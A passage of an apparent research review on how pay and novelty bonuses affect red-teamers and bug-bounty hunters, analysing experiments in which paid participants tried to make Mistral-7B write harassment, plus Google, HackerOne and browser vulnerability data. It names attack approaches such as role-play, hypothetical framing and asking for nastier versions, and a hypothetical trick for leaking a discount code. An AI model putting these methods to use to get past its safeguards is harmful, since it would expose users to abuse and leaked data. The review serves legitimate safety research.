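The evidence for crowding out is weaker than its fame suggests. The MIT Press Reader's *If You Pay a Mouse To Eat a Cookie* describes a review by Esteves-Sorenson and Broce of more than 100 tests of how pay affects performance on enjoyable tasks. None of the tests reported all three measures of performance (time spent, total output and output per hour), which can move in opposite directions. The typical sample was 15 people, too few to detect most effects reliably. Esteves-Sorenson and Broce then replicated the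 standard experiment and concluded that the harm from pay was harder to produce than earlier work had implied.

Replications of related work have had mixed results. *Demotivating incentives and motivation crowding out in charitable giving* (Chao, 2017) found that offering donors thank-you gifts could reduce donations, and a 2024 replication reproduced the result. *Effort for Payment* (Heyman and Ariely, 2004) argued that people care about the size of a reward when it is cash but much less when it is a gift. Two replications with 3,302 people in total confirmed that size matters more for cash, but found that it also matters for gifts. Neither study involved creative work.

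In a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, Irsova and colleagues found that financial incentives had only a weak effect on performance in economics experiments after correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results. Cerasoli and colleagues (2014), in *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance*, drew on 40 years of research and found that incentives better predicted how much people produced, while interest in the task better predicted the quality of their work. Much of that evidence is correlational, but it fits the prediction that paying per successful attack will bring in more attacks without making them more inventive.

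### Rewarding creativity and rewarding output

Most of the experiments so far paid for profits, correct answers or money collected. Paying for originality itself appears to change the result. *Rewards and Creative Performance* (Byron and Khazanchi, 2012) combined 60 studies of children and adults. Rewards that depended on creativity tended to increase it, while rewards for finishing a task, or for performing well by some other standard, tended to reduce it slightly.

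In the bookshop example, paying $50 for every leaked discount code rewards output, while paying it only for leaks by a method that nobody has reported rewards creativity, provided that the triage staff can tell which methods are new. Both schemes pay for results, so the effect of such pay on testers' creativity depends on which results earn it. Byron and Khazanchi also found that rewards for creativity worked better when people received useful feedback on their work and had more choice in how to do it. A programme that takes weeks to answer a report, or prescribes the methods testers may use, would lose some of the benefit. Not all of the 60 studies were experiments, so these findings are less certain than results from randomised comparisons would be.

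Mehta and colleagues (2017), in *Social-Recognition versus Financial Incentives?*, reported five studies that compared cash with public recognition as rewards for creativity. Cash made people more eager to be original, while recognition made them pay more attention to what others would find acceptable.

*Creativity and Incentives* (Charness and Grieco, 2019) reported a more favourable result for recognition. It compared closed creative tasks, which set a goal and constraints, with open ones, which set none. The study had 328 participants, according to Quartz's *Can you pay people to be more creative?* Some received a flat payment, some received a flat payment and learned how they ranked against their peers, and some competed for money in a tournament. The tournament increased creativity only on the closed tasks, while learning one's rank increased it on both. Recognition for the most original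 attack may therefore have a different effect from general praise.

Charness and Grieco suggest that people facing an open task don't know what the judges want, so they can't tell which kind of effort will be rewarded. They cite a model by Erat and Krishnan, which similarly predicts that when a problem is well specified, searchers worry less that the sponsor will judge their solution differently than they do, and even a small prize can make them search. The one exception in the experiment was people who dislike uncertainty. They tend to avoid open tasks, and money could help overcome their reluctance.

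Red-teaming tasks can be closed or open. "Make the assistant reveal the discount code" is fairly closed, because the goal is clear and anyone can check whether a tester has met it, although she may use any method. "Find any way this assistant could harm a customer" is much more open. The experiment gives more reason to expect a prize to work for the first instruction than for the second, but the second is more likely to uncover unfamiliar kinds of failure. An organiser could try to address this by publishing examples of what counts as a new kind of harm, but testers might then all search for harms like those examples.

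Charness and Grieco's experiment used a tournament. A typical bounty is closer to paying people in proportion to their creative output, or paying a bonus to everyone above a threshold. Charness and Grieco used simulations to predict what would happen under those two schemes, but did not test them in the experiment.

Grieco, Llerena and Maltese (2025) let some participants choose between open and closed tasks under either flat or performance-based pay. People were more likely to choose the open task if they felt free to explore, and less likely if they saw a clear goal, particularly when their pay depended on performance. Testers in a programme that offers both specific targets and an open category might therefore favour the targets.

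### Field evidence from real contests

Two field studies of commercial contests show how rivalry affects originality when people compete for real prizes over days instead of an hour in a laboratory. The researchers did not randomly assign people to contests, so other differences between contests or entrants could explain part of the results.

In *Creativity Under Fire* (2020), Daniel Gross studied online contests in which designers can each submit several logos to a client, who rates them as they arrive and pays for one at the end. He measured originality by having a computer compare each image with the designer's earlier ones and with her rivals' images. Designers with a highly rated logo and little competition tended to submit variations on it. When a rival also had a highly rated logo, they were more likely to try something new. When they faced many strong rivals, they tended to stop submitting.

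Some competition can therefore push people away from their own successful ideas, which is what a red-teaming organiser wants. But in the logo contests the client buys only one logo, so a designer earns nothing extra for ten variations on the winner. Many bounties lack this limit and may pay for every variant.

Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, examined 9,661 software contests on TopCoder, a platform where programmers compete to solve set problems. As the number of entrants grew, the average entrant did worse, which is consistent with the prediction that a smaller chance of winning reduces effort. The best entry could still improve, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with an exceptional solution. More entrants improved the best result on uncertain problems, such as those that drew on several fields of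 knowledge, but not on more predictable ones.

This supports Terwiesch and Xu's case for open entry when nobody knows which approach will work. It also shows why an average can mislead, since a public contest could have a lower attack success rate than an in-house team and still produce the most original attack.

### How far the results carry over to red-teaming

Whether these findings apply to red-teaming depends mostly on three of its features. Testers rarely succeed with a new kind of attack, nobody knows how many flaws the system has, and the developer changes the system in response to what testers find.

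| Task | Is success rare? | Is the number of possible finds unknown? | Does the target adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemonade stand | No; most players on the late reward found the school | No; there is one best strategy | No |
| Gold prospecting | Only in the 5% version | No | No |
| Reasoning test | No | No; there are 50 questions | No |
| Open creative tasks | No; anyone can offer an answer | Yes, but there is nothing hidden to find | No |
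| Logo contests | Winning is rare | Yes | Rivals respond, but the brief stays the same |
| Programming contests | Exceptional solutions are rare | Partly; several methods may work | No |

The results on rewarding output probably apply best to red-teaming, since they depend on the choice between repeating what works and trying something else, which red-teamers also face. The effects would probably differ in size, because most of the laboratory subjects were students with no special skill in the task, and they worked for about an hour. Experienced red-teamers may know from previous programmes which unfamiliar attacks are worth trying, and they may care more about their reputation than the fee.

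Red-teamers may give up sooner than the players in the lemonade game did, because they don't know how many flaws there are to find. The players knew from the letter that other locations existed and that nobody had tried them. A red-teamer who finds nothing after ten hours cannot tell whether she is searching badly or there is nothing left to find.

A target that adapts could lead testers to explore more or less. In the lemonade game, the late reward works because customers at the school want the same drink in every round, so a player who discovers it early can profit from it for the rest of the game. If the bookshop blocks the poem trick the day after a tester reports it, she can't use it later. A reward for later success then gives her less reason to explore now, or a reason to hold back her report until the reward begins. But the bookshop's fixes also make old tricks worthless, which gives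 her more reason to look for new ones. These experiments can't show which effect is stronger, because none of them changed the task in response to what people found.

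## Two experiments that paid red-teamers for novelty

*Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2025) reports two experiments in which people attacked a real language model under different payment rules. Some participants earned more for more harmful outputs. Others earned more only if the outputs were also unlike those already found, a rule similar to one Rehse and colleagues suggested in their 2024 proposal for a red-teaming market. The second rule did worse than the first in both experiments, although the researchers had expected it to produce outputs that were both harmful and new.

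The 2025 paper is an unfinished draft. It lacks most of its results tables and gives the number of participants as "over 200" in two places and as 521 and 554 in another. The three researchers completed the study for a chapter of Walter's doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems* (2026), which includes the tables, gives the total as 1,075 people and corrects some of the draft's claims.

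### The task and the novelty score

The researchers recruited 521 people in April 2025 and 554 in July through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. All lived in the United States and had agreed to see harmful material. Each person had three chats with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a small language model from 2023, and tried to make it write something harassing. Participants could use any method and end a chat whenever they liked. The median participant finished in 34 minutes in April and 37 in July.

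The researchers chose this model because its safeguards were weak enough for some novices to succeed. OpenAI's moderation software rated each of the model's replies from 0 (not harassing) to 1 (very harassing), and participants saw the rating immediately.

A second program scored novelty by distance in meaning, but it compared the model's replies instead of the testers' attacks. It turned each reply into a list of 1,536 numbers, called an embedding. For two replies with embeddings x and y, the distance between them is

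1 − (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

This distance is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. A reply's novelty score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on its distance from the nearest earlier reply. If a new reply is 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 away from three earlier ones, only the 0.2 counts.

The program compared each reply with all earlier replies obtained by anyone in the same group, except those from the current chat. A participant could therefore refine an attack within a chat without lowering her score. Novelty became harder as the experiment went on, because the pool of earlier replies kept growing.

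### How the bonuses worked

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a control group or a novelty group. Everyone received a fixed payment plus a bonus for the best reply in each chat. In the control group, the bonus was a set maximum multiplied by the harassment score, and participants never saw the novelty scores. In the novelty group, the researchers also multiplied the bonus by the novelty score, which participants could see. The novelty multiplier ranged from 0 to 1 in April and from 1 to 2 in July.

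Suppose the maximum bonus is £1 per chat, and the July scale simply adds 1 to each novelty score. (The £1 and the two replies are invented.)

| Payment rule | Harsh but familiar reply (harassment 0.8, novelty 0.3) | Milder but newer reply (harassment 0.4, novelty 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Control group, both months | £0.80 | £0.40 |
| Novelty group, April | £0.24 | £0.24 |
| Novelty group, July | £1.04 | £0.64 |

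For the same reply, the novelty group could earn at most as much as the control group in April and at least as much in July. The researchers tried both pay scales because lower pay might reduce effort. If the novelty group still did worse in July, lower pay could not be the reason.

But the new scale also made the bonus depend less on novelty. In April, doubling a reply's novelty from 0.3 to 0.6 doubled the bonus, while in July the same increase raised it by only 23%. So although the July experiment paid more, it was a weaker test of paying for novelty.

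The July rule also differed slightly from the researchers' main measure of success, which was harassment multiplied by novelty on the 0-to-1 scale. The two replies in the table score the same on that measure, but the July rule would have paid 40p more for the familiar one.

### Less harassment and no more novelty

Walter reports the average scores for each participant's best reply per chat, where "best" means the highest product of harassment and novelty.

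| Average score | Control, April | Novelty group, April | Control, July | Novelty group, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.222 | 0.160 | 0.241 | 0.187 |
| Novelty | 0.370 | 0.374 | 0.354 | 0.358 |
| Harassment × novelty | 0.092 | 0.072 | 0.097 | 0.079 |

The novelty bonus left novelty almost unchanged. It reduced harassment by 28% in April and about 23% in July, and it reduced the product of novelty and harassment by 22% and 18%. Testers paid for both qualities might sensibly have accepted less harassment if they had gained more novelty in return.

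The statistical evidence that the bonus did harm is moderate. The researchers reported p-values of 0.025 and 0.037, each the probability that the control group would lead by at least this much if the payment rule made no difference. But they had registered the opposite prediction before collecting data, so a fairer test allows for a gap in either direction. That raises the p-values to 0.050 and 0.074. Walter describes both results as statistically significant, although the July figure misses the usual cut-off of 0.05.

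The two experiments agree, which makes chance a less likely explanation, and the fall in harassment (two-sided p = 0.005) is clearer than the fall in the product (p = 0.016). But the July gap almost disappears among the last 5% of replies, where the control group averaged 0.110 and the novelty group 0.104. Novelty scores are easiest to compare there, because the pool is large by then and one more reply hardly changes it. There is good evidence that the bonus did not help in either month, but the evidence that it did harm is weaker for July than for April.

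### An advantage built into the formula

The draft reported one success for the novelty bonus. In April, the novelty group produced more novelty-weighted harassment per pound of bonus than the control group. The draft attributed this partly to how the bonuses worked, while the dissertation calls the advantage an artefact of the payment rule.

The arithmetic supports the dissertation. In April, the novelty group's bonus for a chat was the maximum bonus multiplied by the same product the researchers used to measure success. Each pound of bonus therefore bought the same amount of measured success, however well or badly people performed. The control group's bonus depended only on harassment, and novelty could not exceed 1, so a pound paid to that group could never buy more measured success and nearly always bought less.

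In April, the novelty group's average bonus was less than a third of the control group's. In July, when the formula no longer guaranteed the result, the control group gave better value.

### Whether people tried less hard

In April, the novelty group sent fewer messages per chat than the control group (8.5 against 9.3) and wrote fewer words (111 against 130). The draft reported no significant difference in effort in either experiment, but the dissertation corrects this for April. In July, the two groups sent almost the same number of messages, and the novelty group wrote slightly more words, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

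Rehse, Valet and Walter conclude that reduced effort was not the main cause of the poor results, since the novelty group still did worse in July. The July experiment makes low pay an unlikely cause, but it is weaker evidence against reduced effort, because message counts don't measure how hard people were thinking. A participant who kept seeing low novelty scores might have kept sending messages but stopped looking for better ideas. In both experiments, the novelty group tried slightly fewer kinds of attack per chat (2.81 against 3.15 in April, and 2.99 against 3.23 in July).

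The researchers think that people struggled to pursue two goals at once. They point out that the novelty group got less harassment than the control group from most strategies. For example, April participants who presented their request as a hypothetical situation averaged 0.24 in the novelty group and 0.34 in the control group. Divided attention could explain this result, but so could reduced effort. Participants also chose their own strategies, so the comparison is not randomised, and those who chose hypothetical situations may have been more skilled in one group than in the other.

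It is also hard to tell whether the novelty score or the money changed people's behaviour, because the novelty group both saw the score and earned money for it. The score alone may have distracted them. A third group that saw the score but earned a bonus only for harassment would have helped to separate the two effects.

### Leaving out the weak replies

The novelty bonus looks better when the researchers count only replies above a certain level of harassment. Among replies with a harassment score of at least 0.5, average novelty was 0.425 in the novelty group and 0.406 in the control group in April, and 0.419 and 0.403 in July. The researchers tried four cut-offs in each experiment, and novelty was significantly higher in the novelty group at all but the highest cut-off in April. The product of harassment and novelty was also higher at three cut-offs in April, but only at the highest one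 in July.

From this, they conclude that novelty bonuses can spread testers out, provided the organiser first sets a minimum level of harm. But the bonus itself affected which replies met that minimum. Suppose each group has ten skilled testers, whose replies always have a novelty of 0.5, and ten unskilled testers, whose replies always have a novelty of 0.3. In the control group, all 20 get a harmful reply, and the average novelty is 0.4. In the novelty group, the extra goal confuses the unskilled testers and none of them succeeds, so the average among harmful replies is 0.5. The bonus appears to have raised novelty by a quarter, but nobody's replies became more novel, and the developer has lost ten harmful replies it needed to see.

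The real groups may not have behaved like this, but the comparison cannot rule it out. The comparison also counts replies instead of people, so one participant with many successful replies can strongly affect the average. In a better test, researchers would announce the minimum in advance to one randomly chosen group, then count the distinct harmful replies each group found.

The researchers' advice about recruitment has a similar problem. They found that the better-performing half of the participants produced nearly all of the novelty-weighted harassment, and concluded that choosing skilled testers matters more than designing incentives for weak ones. However, they divided participants by bonus size, and bonuses depended on harassment, so the top half was bound to have produced more. Skill may well matter more than pay, but the experiments did not compare recruiting experts with changing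 the bonus.

### New topics and new methods

The novelty group sent more varied messages to the model than the control group did, but the difference, though statistically clear, was tiny. In April, the novelty group's messages were on average about 0.3% further from the centre of that group's messages than the control group's were from the centre of its own. In July, they were about 0.2% further. The model's best replies were also slightly more varied in the novelty group, but those differences could be due to chance.

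Even a large rise in the novelty score might not have meant that testers were finding new ways to attack, because the score measures how unusual the model's reply is. In the bookshop example, the French translation and the poem are different methods, but both reveal the same discount code, so the second discovery would get no novelty credit if the program scored only the leaked code. A tester could also use the same method to get an insult written as a tweet and then one written as a chant, and receive a high novelty score for the second.

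The researchers' own analysis shows this weakness. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 sort the participants' attacks into categories such as role-play, insults and hypothetical situations. Average novelty in April differed little between categories, from about 0.33 to 0.43, while average harassment differed much more.

| What participants did (April) | Average harassment score |
|---|---|
| Asked for more examples or nastier versions | 0.55 to 0.58 |
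| Asked the model to play a role or impersonate someone | 0.44 to 0.52 |
| Used hate speech, insulted the model or others, or promoted violence | 0.19 to 0.35 |

The methods in the last row were the most popular in both groups. Many participants seem to have assumed that abusing the model would make it abusive in return. They might have had more success with another method, but the novelty score only showed them when a reply resembled earlier ones, not what to try next.

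An organiser who wants new methods would therefore have to score the method as well as the output, probably with expert judges. One automatic novelty bonus failed in the experiments, but it is still unclear whether a bonus awarded by such judges would work.

### How far the results apply

Every participant in these experiments could earn a bonus for what they found, so there was no comparison group on fixed pay or no pay. The results therefore cannot show whether paying for results makes red-teamers more or less creative. They also cannot show whether outsiders search differently from a developer's staff, because nobody from the developer took part.

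The participants were online survey-takers with about half an hour to learn an unfamiliar task. Experienced red-teamers might find it easier to look for harm and novelty together, because they already know several methods that work. The experiments covered only one kind of harm, and the target was much weaker than current models. Most attempts would fail on a better-defended model, so a formula that multiplies harm by novelty would pay almost nothing for most new ideas, which could discourage exploration further.

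Other research on creative work suggests that paying for two qualities does not always backfire. According to Walter, a 2017 experiment by Laske and Schroeder found that rewards led to innovation only when they covered both quantity and originality. A 2024 study by Speckbacher and Wiernsperger found that rewarding both novelty and usefulness could reduce one of them. Red-teaming may be closer to the case in the 2024 study, because an unfamiliar attack is often less likely to work.

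Earlier experiments on crowdwork help explain why a bonus might have little effect on novices. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Slivkins, Suri and Vaughan (2015) randomly varied bonuses on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Bonuses for good work improved quality on some tasks, such as proofreading, but not on others. They worked when people could do better by trying harder and the bonus was large enough to get their attention. Proofreaders will probably catch more mistakes if they read more slowly, but a novice red-teamer who spends longer insulting a model may get no further because she lacks a better method.

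Ho and colleagues also found signs that workers on a fixed fee still thought they might lose it if their work was poor. If researchers added a fixed-pay group to the red-teaming experiments, its members might also search for easy successes to protect their fee, unless the researchers promised to pay people who found nothing.

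## Software bug bounties: higher rewards and comparisons with in-house teams

Software companies have paid bug bounties for decades, and their records cover years of work by thousands of people, many of them experienced. The red-teaming experiments gave novices about half an hour. The bounty records can help show whether outsiders find better flaws when the pay rises, and whether they find different flaws than employees do. But bounty hunters weren't randomly assigned to pay schemes, so other explanations for any differences are harder to rule out.

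### Google's higher rewards

Google pays outsiders who report security flaws in its websites and apps. In July 2024 it raised the top reward, for flaws that would let an attacker run commands on its servers, from $31,337 to $101,010. Rewards rose most for flaws in its most sensitive products, which it calls Tier 0, and hardly changed for low-priority ones.

An analysis of the programme's records covers 957 flaws that 487 bounty hunters reported in 2023 and 2024. The analysts compared the months before and after the change in rewards, and used two other Google programmes, whose rewards had stayed the same, as controls.

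| Kind of report | Change in monthly average | p-value | Estimated jump in July 2024 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All flaws | +12.94 | 0.007 | +10.08 | 0.27 |
| High severity or above | +5.45 | 0.023 | +6.33 | 0.42 |
| High merit | +3.17 | under 0.001 | +3.95 | 0.067 |
| Top tier | +3.00 | under 0.001 | +2.34 | 0.028 |

The total rose by about 37%. The comparison programmes had no significant change in any of these kinds of report.

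Reports might already have been increasing before July 2024, so a higher average afterward does not prove that the higher rewards caused the increase. The analysts therefore fitted one trend line to the months before the change and another to the months after, and measured the gap between them in July. For all flaws, the estimated jump was about 10 reports a month, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 8 to a rise of 28, so there may have been no jump.

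Only the top tier had a statistically significant jump, and that could be due to chance. Four independent tests have about a 19% chance of producing at least one such result when nothing has changed. But the method can also miss a real effect, because reports might rise gradually. A serious flaw may take months to find, and news of a reward takes time to spread.

Google also launched a separate programme for its cloud products in October 2024, with similar rewards, and the publicity may itself have attracted reports. When the analysts removed cloud flaws, which had made up about 40% of the total before the split, they no longer found a significant increase overall, though top-tier and high-merit reports still rose. A large grant to a few leading bounty hunters that December drew them away from ordinary bounty work, which may have hidden part of the overall effect.

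Google also changed its reward categories when it raised rewards. The old table had a single category, worth up to $13,337, for logic flaws that leak data or bypass important security controls. The new table split this category into three, according to the data at risk. In the top tier, a flaw that exposed sensitive personal information now earned $50,000, while one that affected less sensitive data still earned $13,337. Bounty hunters therefore learned more about what Google wanted just as rewards rose, and the records are not enough to separate the two effects.

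### How strongly findings responded to pay

Elasticity is the percentage change in findings divided by the percentage change in reward. At an elasticity of 1, doubling the reward doubles the findings.

| Kind of report | Reports per month, before and after | Average reward, before and after | Elasticity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High severity or above | 9.88 to 15.33 | $2,292 to $7,558 | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 |
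| High merit | 1.50 to 4.67 | $5,064 to $13,017 | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 |

High-severity reports rose by 55% and their average reward by 230%, so the ratio of report growth to reward growth was 0.24. High-merit reports rose by 211% and their average reward by 157%, a ratio of 1.34. For top-tier flaws, the analysts estimated an elasticity of 7.24, with an interval from 2.20 to 32.44.

The intervals are wide because there were few reports. High-merit reports averaged 1.50 a month over 18 months, or 27 in total, and 4.67 a month over the next six, or 28 in total. The interval for high merit includes 1, so these reports may not have risen faster than the pay. It also overlaps the interval for high severity.

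The estimates also depend on how the reward is measured. The analysts used the average amount Google paid, which partly reflects what people happened to find. Dividing the 211% increase in high-merit reports by the 222% increase in the top advertised reward gives an elasticity of 0.95 instead of 1.34.

Extra findings can be expensive even when elasticity is high. If the averages cover every report in each group, Google's monthly spending on high-severity reports rose from about $22,700 to $115,900, an increase of about $17,000 for each additional report. The figure for high-merit reports is also about $17,000. Both figures are well above the average rewards because Google paid the new rates for every report, including those it would have received anyway.

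### Merit as a measure of creativity

The "high merit" label is the closest measure of creativity in these records. Google's reviewers give it to reports of exceptional quality, which the analysts say are often also novel. The increase is therefore some evidence that higher rewards can bring in more original work.

But the label combines originality with other qualities. In the bookshop example, someone might report the familiar translation trick with a full record of the conversation, an explanation of the cause and a suggested fix. A reviewer could reasonably call the report excellent even though the method is old. Higher rewards give people a reason both to write better reports and to look for more unusual flaws.

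Reviewers' standards may also have shifted. Reviewers probably know which rewards apply when they judge reports, and they might look more closely at a report that could earn $101,010. A stronger test would ask experts to score a mix of reports from before and after the change, with dates and payments removed, and to rate novelty separately from presentation.

### Who found the additional flaws

Both newcomers and veterans, who had reported to the programme before, contributed. Veterans accounted for a larger share of top-tier and high-merit reports after the change. The mix of reports also shifted away from Tier 2, which covers ordinary Google applications. Veterans appear to have redirected their effort towards better-paid targets, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts.

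The number of newcomers each month stayed roughly flat in 2024, but a small group of them found more flaws in their first six months than earlier newcomers had. The increase did not come from one exceptional person, and none of the highly productive newcomers had moved from another Google programme.

The analysts explain this pattern by distinguishing professional bounty hunters from people who come across a flaw while using a product. Accidental finders need enough money to make writing a report worthwhile, but a larger reward will not lead them to stumble on more flaws. A professional can decide to spend three weeks on a difficult target if the reward covers her time. On this account, some veterans could already have found top-tier flaws, and the new rewards made the search worth their time.

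Some of the productive newcomers may have come from other companies' programmes, so part of Google's gain may have been those companies' loss. The analysts had no records of what testers did elsewhere, so they could not tell whether the higher rewards increased the total amount of testing.

Figures up to September 2025 are less clear. Total reports kept growing, but top-tier and high-merit reports tapered off later in the year, perhaps because people had already found the easier flaws. The number of newcomers rose, possibly as a delayed response to the rewards or because AI tools for finding flaws had improved.

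The comparison programmes also became less useful in 2025, because Google added AI products to one of them. High-merit reports to that programme rose too, and most of the additional ones concerned the AI products. New targets, as well as higher rewards, may therefore attract high-merit reports.

### Lower estimates from HackerOne

Earlier evidence suggested that bounty hunters respond only weakly to money. In *Hacking for good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) studied how many valid reports each programme received per month on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for other organisations. Using more than 3,800 observations from August 2014 to January 2020, they estimated an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2 at the median, so a 10% higher reward would bring in 1% to 2% more reports.

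They concluded that bounty hunters care largely about things other than money, and that companies with small budgets can still benefit from a bounty. That conclusion suits HackerOne, which employed Ng. Elasticity could also be low because a product has few flaws left or because most people find the same ones, so that a higher reward produces much more searching but few additional valid reports.

The two sets of estimates differ less than they first appear to. Sridhar and Ng counted all valid reports and had no measure of severity. Google's elasticity for high-severity flaws, 0.24, is close to their range. The estimates differ widely only for top-tier and high-merit reports, which are a small part of any programme's total. Counting every valid report equally could hide a substantial change in the best ones.

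The size of the reward may also matter. Sridhar and Ng put the median bounty at $800. A professional is unlikely to change her plans if that rises to $900, but she might for an increase of almost $70,000. An elasticity estimated from small changes in ordinary rewards may therefore not apply when the highest rewards triple.

Comparisons between programmes can also understate the effect of pay. Suppose a company with a well-defended product offers $5,000 per flaw, and another with a poorly defended product offers $500. The second may receive more reports because its flaws are easier to find, which makes the higher reward look ineffective. Sridhar and Ng used statistical methods to reduce such problems, but they lacked data on scope and acknowledged that omitting scope and severity could bias their results. Their model accounted for about 40% of the variation in reports.

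Sridhar's earlier thesis, also called *Hacking for Good*, reported the same low range for elasticity. But it found that new programmes reduced the number of reports to existing ones, while the published article found no statistically significant effect, so it remains uncertain how much programmes take testers from one another.

### Outsiders and staff on the same software

None of these estimates shows whether outsiders find flaws that employees would miss. Web browsers provide better evidence, because employees and outsiders report flaws in the same product to the same public database. In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) compared employees' and outsiders' reports for Firefox from 2012 to 2022 and for Chromium, the open-source project that supplies most of Google Chrome's code, from 2008 to 2022.

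| | Chromium, outsiders | Chromium, internal | Firefox, outsiders | Firefox, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid reports | 12,221 | 13,137 | 1,837 | 4,229 |
| Most common weakness | Using memory already released | Going outside a block of memory | Going outside a block of memory | Going outside a block of memory |
| Share affecting stable releases | 78.9% | 50.1% | 57.8% | 45.9% |

Outsiders concentrated more on stable releases, which ordinary users have, and less on development releases, which are mainly for testing. In Firefox, they most often reported flaws in the code that handles the structure of web pages, while internal reports most often concerned the code that compiles JavaScript, the main programming language of websites. In both browsers, outsiders also reported more of the critical flaws.

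Bounty hunters and internal staff differed significantly in the severity of the flaws they found, the type of weakness, the part of the browser and the programming language, so Atefi and colleagues concluded that bounty programmes complement internal teams. The differences remained significant in stable releases alone, so they did not arise merely because the two groups tested different versions. In stable releases of Chromium, however, the groups no longer differed in the weakness they reported most often, which was accessing memory outside an allocated block.

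Even a small difference can be statistically significant among 25,000 reports, so significance is a poor guide to the size of these differences. The two groups may also find different mixes of flaws even if each is capable of finding everything the other found. For example, employees might find 60 memory flaws and 40 permission flaws, while outsiders find 40 memory flaws and 60 permission flaws.

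Chromium's internal reports include those from ClusterFuzz, Google's automated testing tool, so some of the apparent difference between outsiders and employees may be a difference between people and software. Such a tool may be very good at finding memory errors but poor at detecting a permission rule that makes no sense. The researchers also did not compare paid outsiders with unpaid ones, so the results cannot show how much the bounty contributed.

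### How often people find the same flaw

Rediscovery also indicates how unusual a finding is. If several people independently report the same flaw, it was probably easy to find. Atefi and colleagues counted a rediscovery when a different person reported a flaw that was already in the database.

| | Chromium, stable | Chromium, development | Firefox, stable | Firefox, development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
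| Flaws that someone rediscovered | 8.63% | 4.26% | 9.27% | 12.37% |
| Outside reporters | 1,297 | 198 | 413 | 285 |
| Average days to fix | 81 | 12 | 74 | 103 |

More than 90% of the flaws in stable releases had only one finder on record. Even an easily found flaw could have only one recorded finder, because nobody else can find it in the updated version once a developer fixes it, and someone who suspects that a report is a duplicate may not submit it.

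The rediscovery rate also depends on how many people are searching and how long they have. Chromium's stable releases had more rediscoveries than its development releases, but they also had over six times as many outside reporters, and their flaws took more than six times as long to fix. Considering all three measures, Atefi and colleagues judged that flaws in stable releases were harder to find, which suggests that testing during development removes many of the easy ones.

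Rediscoveries were most common in the first few days after a report and then became much rarer. Many people seem able to find the same limited set of flaws quickly, while other flaws may stay hidden for a long time.

Higher rewards may draw people towards the same flaws. Critical flaws earn larger rewards, and in both browsers people rediscovered them more often than most other flaws. Atefi and colleagues suggest that programmes should consider more than severity when setting rewards. A programme could, for example, pay more for flaws in parts of the software that few people examine. This might not work, since in the red-teaming experiments a bonus for novelty did not make the novices' findings more novel.

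### Flaws that attackers used

Unusual findings are not always important. Atefi and colleagues identified 37 flaws in Chromium and 18 in Firefox that attackers had exploited, to see whether bounty hunters look for the flaws that matter most to attackers.

All 37 exploited Chromium flaws affected stable releases, compared with 78.9% of outsiders' reports, and about 71% were high severity, compared with 45%. In Firefox, about 63% of the exploited flaws were critical, compared with 26% of outsiders' reports. The exploited Firefox flaws most often affected XPConnect, a component outsiders seldom reported on. The researchers concluded that bounties would be more useful if they directed people towards the kinds of flaw that attackers exploit.

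The types of weakness overlapped more. Reading or writing outside a block of memory was the most common type among exploited flaws in both browsers, and it was also common in outsiders' reports. With so few exploited flaws, however, a real difference could easily go undetected.

A mismatch between the flaws that bounty hunters report and those that attackers exploit also does not necessarily mean that a bounty is failing. Once a developer fixes a reported flaw, attackers lose the chance to exploit it, so the flaws they do exploit are likely to be ones that bounty hunters missed or reported too late.

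### The cost of bounties and salaries

Bounties can be worthwhile even if outsiders are no more creative than employees, as long as the outsiders find flaws more cheaply. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined about three years of bounty payments for Chrome and Firefox.

| | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | About $580,000 | About $570,000 |
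| Bounties paid | 501 | 190 |
| Average per bounty | About $1,160 | About $3,000 |
| Share of patched flaws in security advisories | 28% | 24% |

The study concluded that both programmes were economically efficient compared with hiring full-time security researchers. According to SecurityWeek, it estimated that bounties were between two and hundreds of times more cost-effective. The width of that range shows how much the estimate depends on assumptions about what an employee would find.

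Suppose that employing a security researcher costs $150,000 a year, an invented figure. Chrome's bounties turned up 167 flaws a year for about $193,000, so each employee would have to find about 130 flaws a year to match their cost per flaw. To match Firefox's bounties, each would have to find about 50.

Bounties are cheap partly because bounty hunters aren't paid for unsuccessful searches. Finifter and colleagues found that bounty work typically paid less than a full-time job, and that recipients had most commonly received only one reward. Manso's model suggests that leaving failures unpaid can also discourage exploration.

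Chrome offered low expected payments with a chance of a much larger one, while Firefox paid fixed amounts. Chrome paid for more than twice as many findings at a similar total cost. The chance of a large reward may have contributed to this difference, but the browsers also differed in their design and in the flaws available to find. Firefox had far more critical flaws, which Finifter and colleagues attributed to a difference in architecture.

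Rewards are only part of what a bug bounty costs a company. Sridhar and Ng describe a later analysis that put the average programme on HackerOne and another platform, Bugcrowd, at $85,000 a year, less than the cost of two software engineers in the United Kingdom. That figure left out platform subscriptions, management and triage. Triage can be expensive for programmes that are open to everyone. Sridhar and Ng report that these attract 3.5 times as many bounty hunters as invitation-only programmes, but about ten times as many invalid reports. Staff have to read those reports and fix the flaws described in the valid ones, so a company that runs a bounty still needs a security team.

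## What contestants, hourly workers, staff and volunteers have found in AI systems

AI red-teaming has no shared public record of flaws comparable to the records kept for web browsers. Each exercise has used its own testers, targets and way of counting, so the results are better evidence of what an arrangement can produce than of which arrangement is best.

Even basic information about pay is incomplete. In an appendix to their 2026 review, Feffer and colleagues list the incentives for only 14 of the 38 exercises with human testers. Twelve offered money, but some paid crowdworkers a flat fee and others paid bounty hunters only if they succeeded. Rates varied widely. A study of harmful stereotypes in Korea paid each participant $38 for a session of under an hour, while another study paid cybersecurity professionals $2,000 for ten hours.

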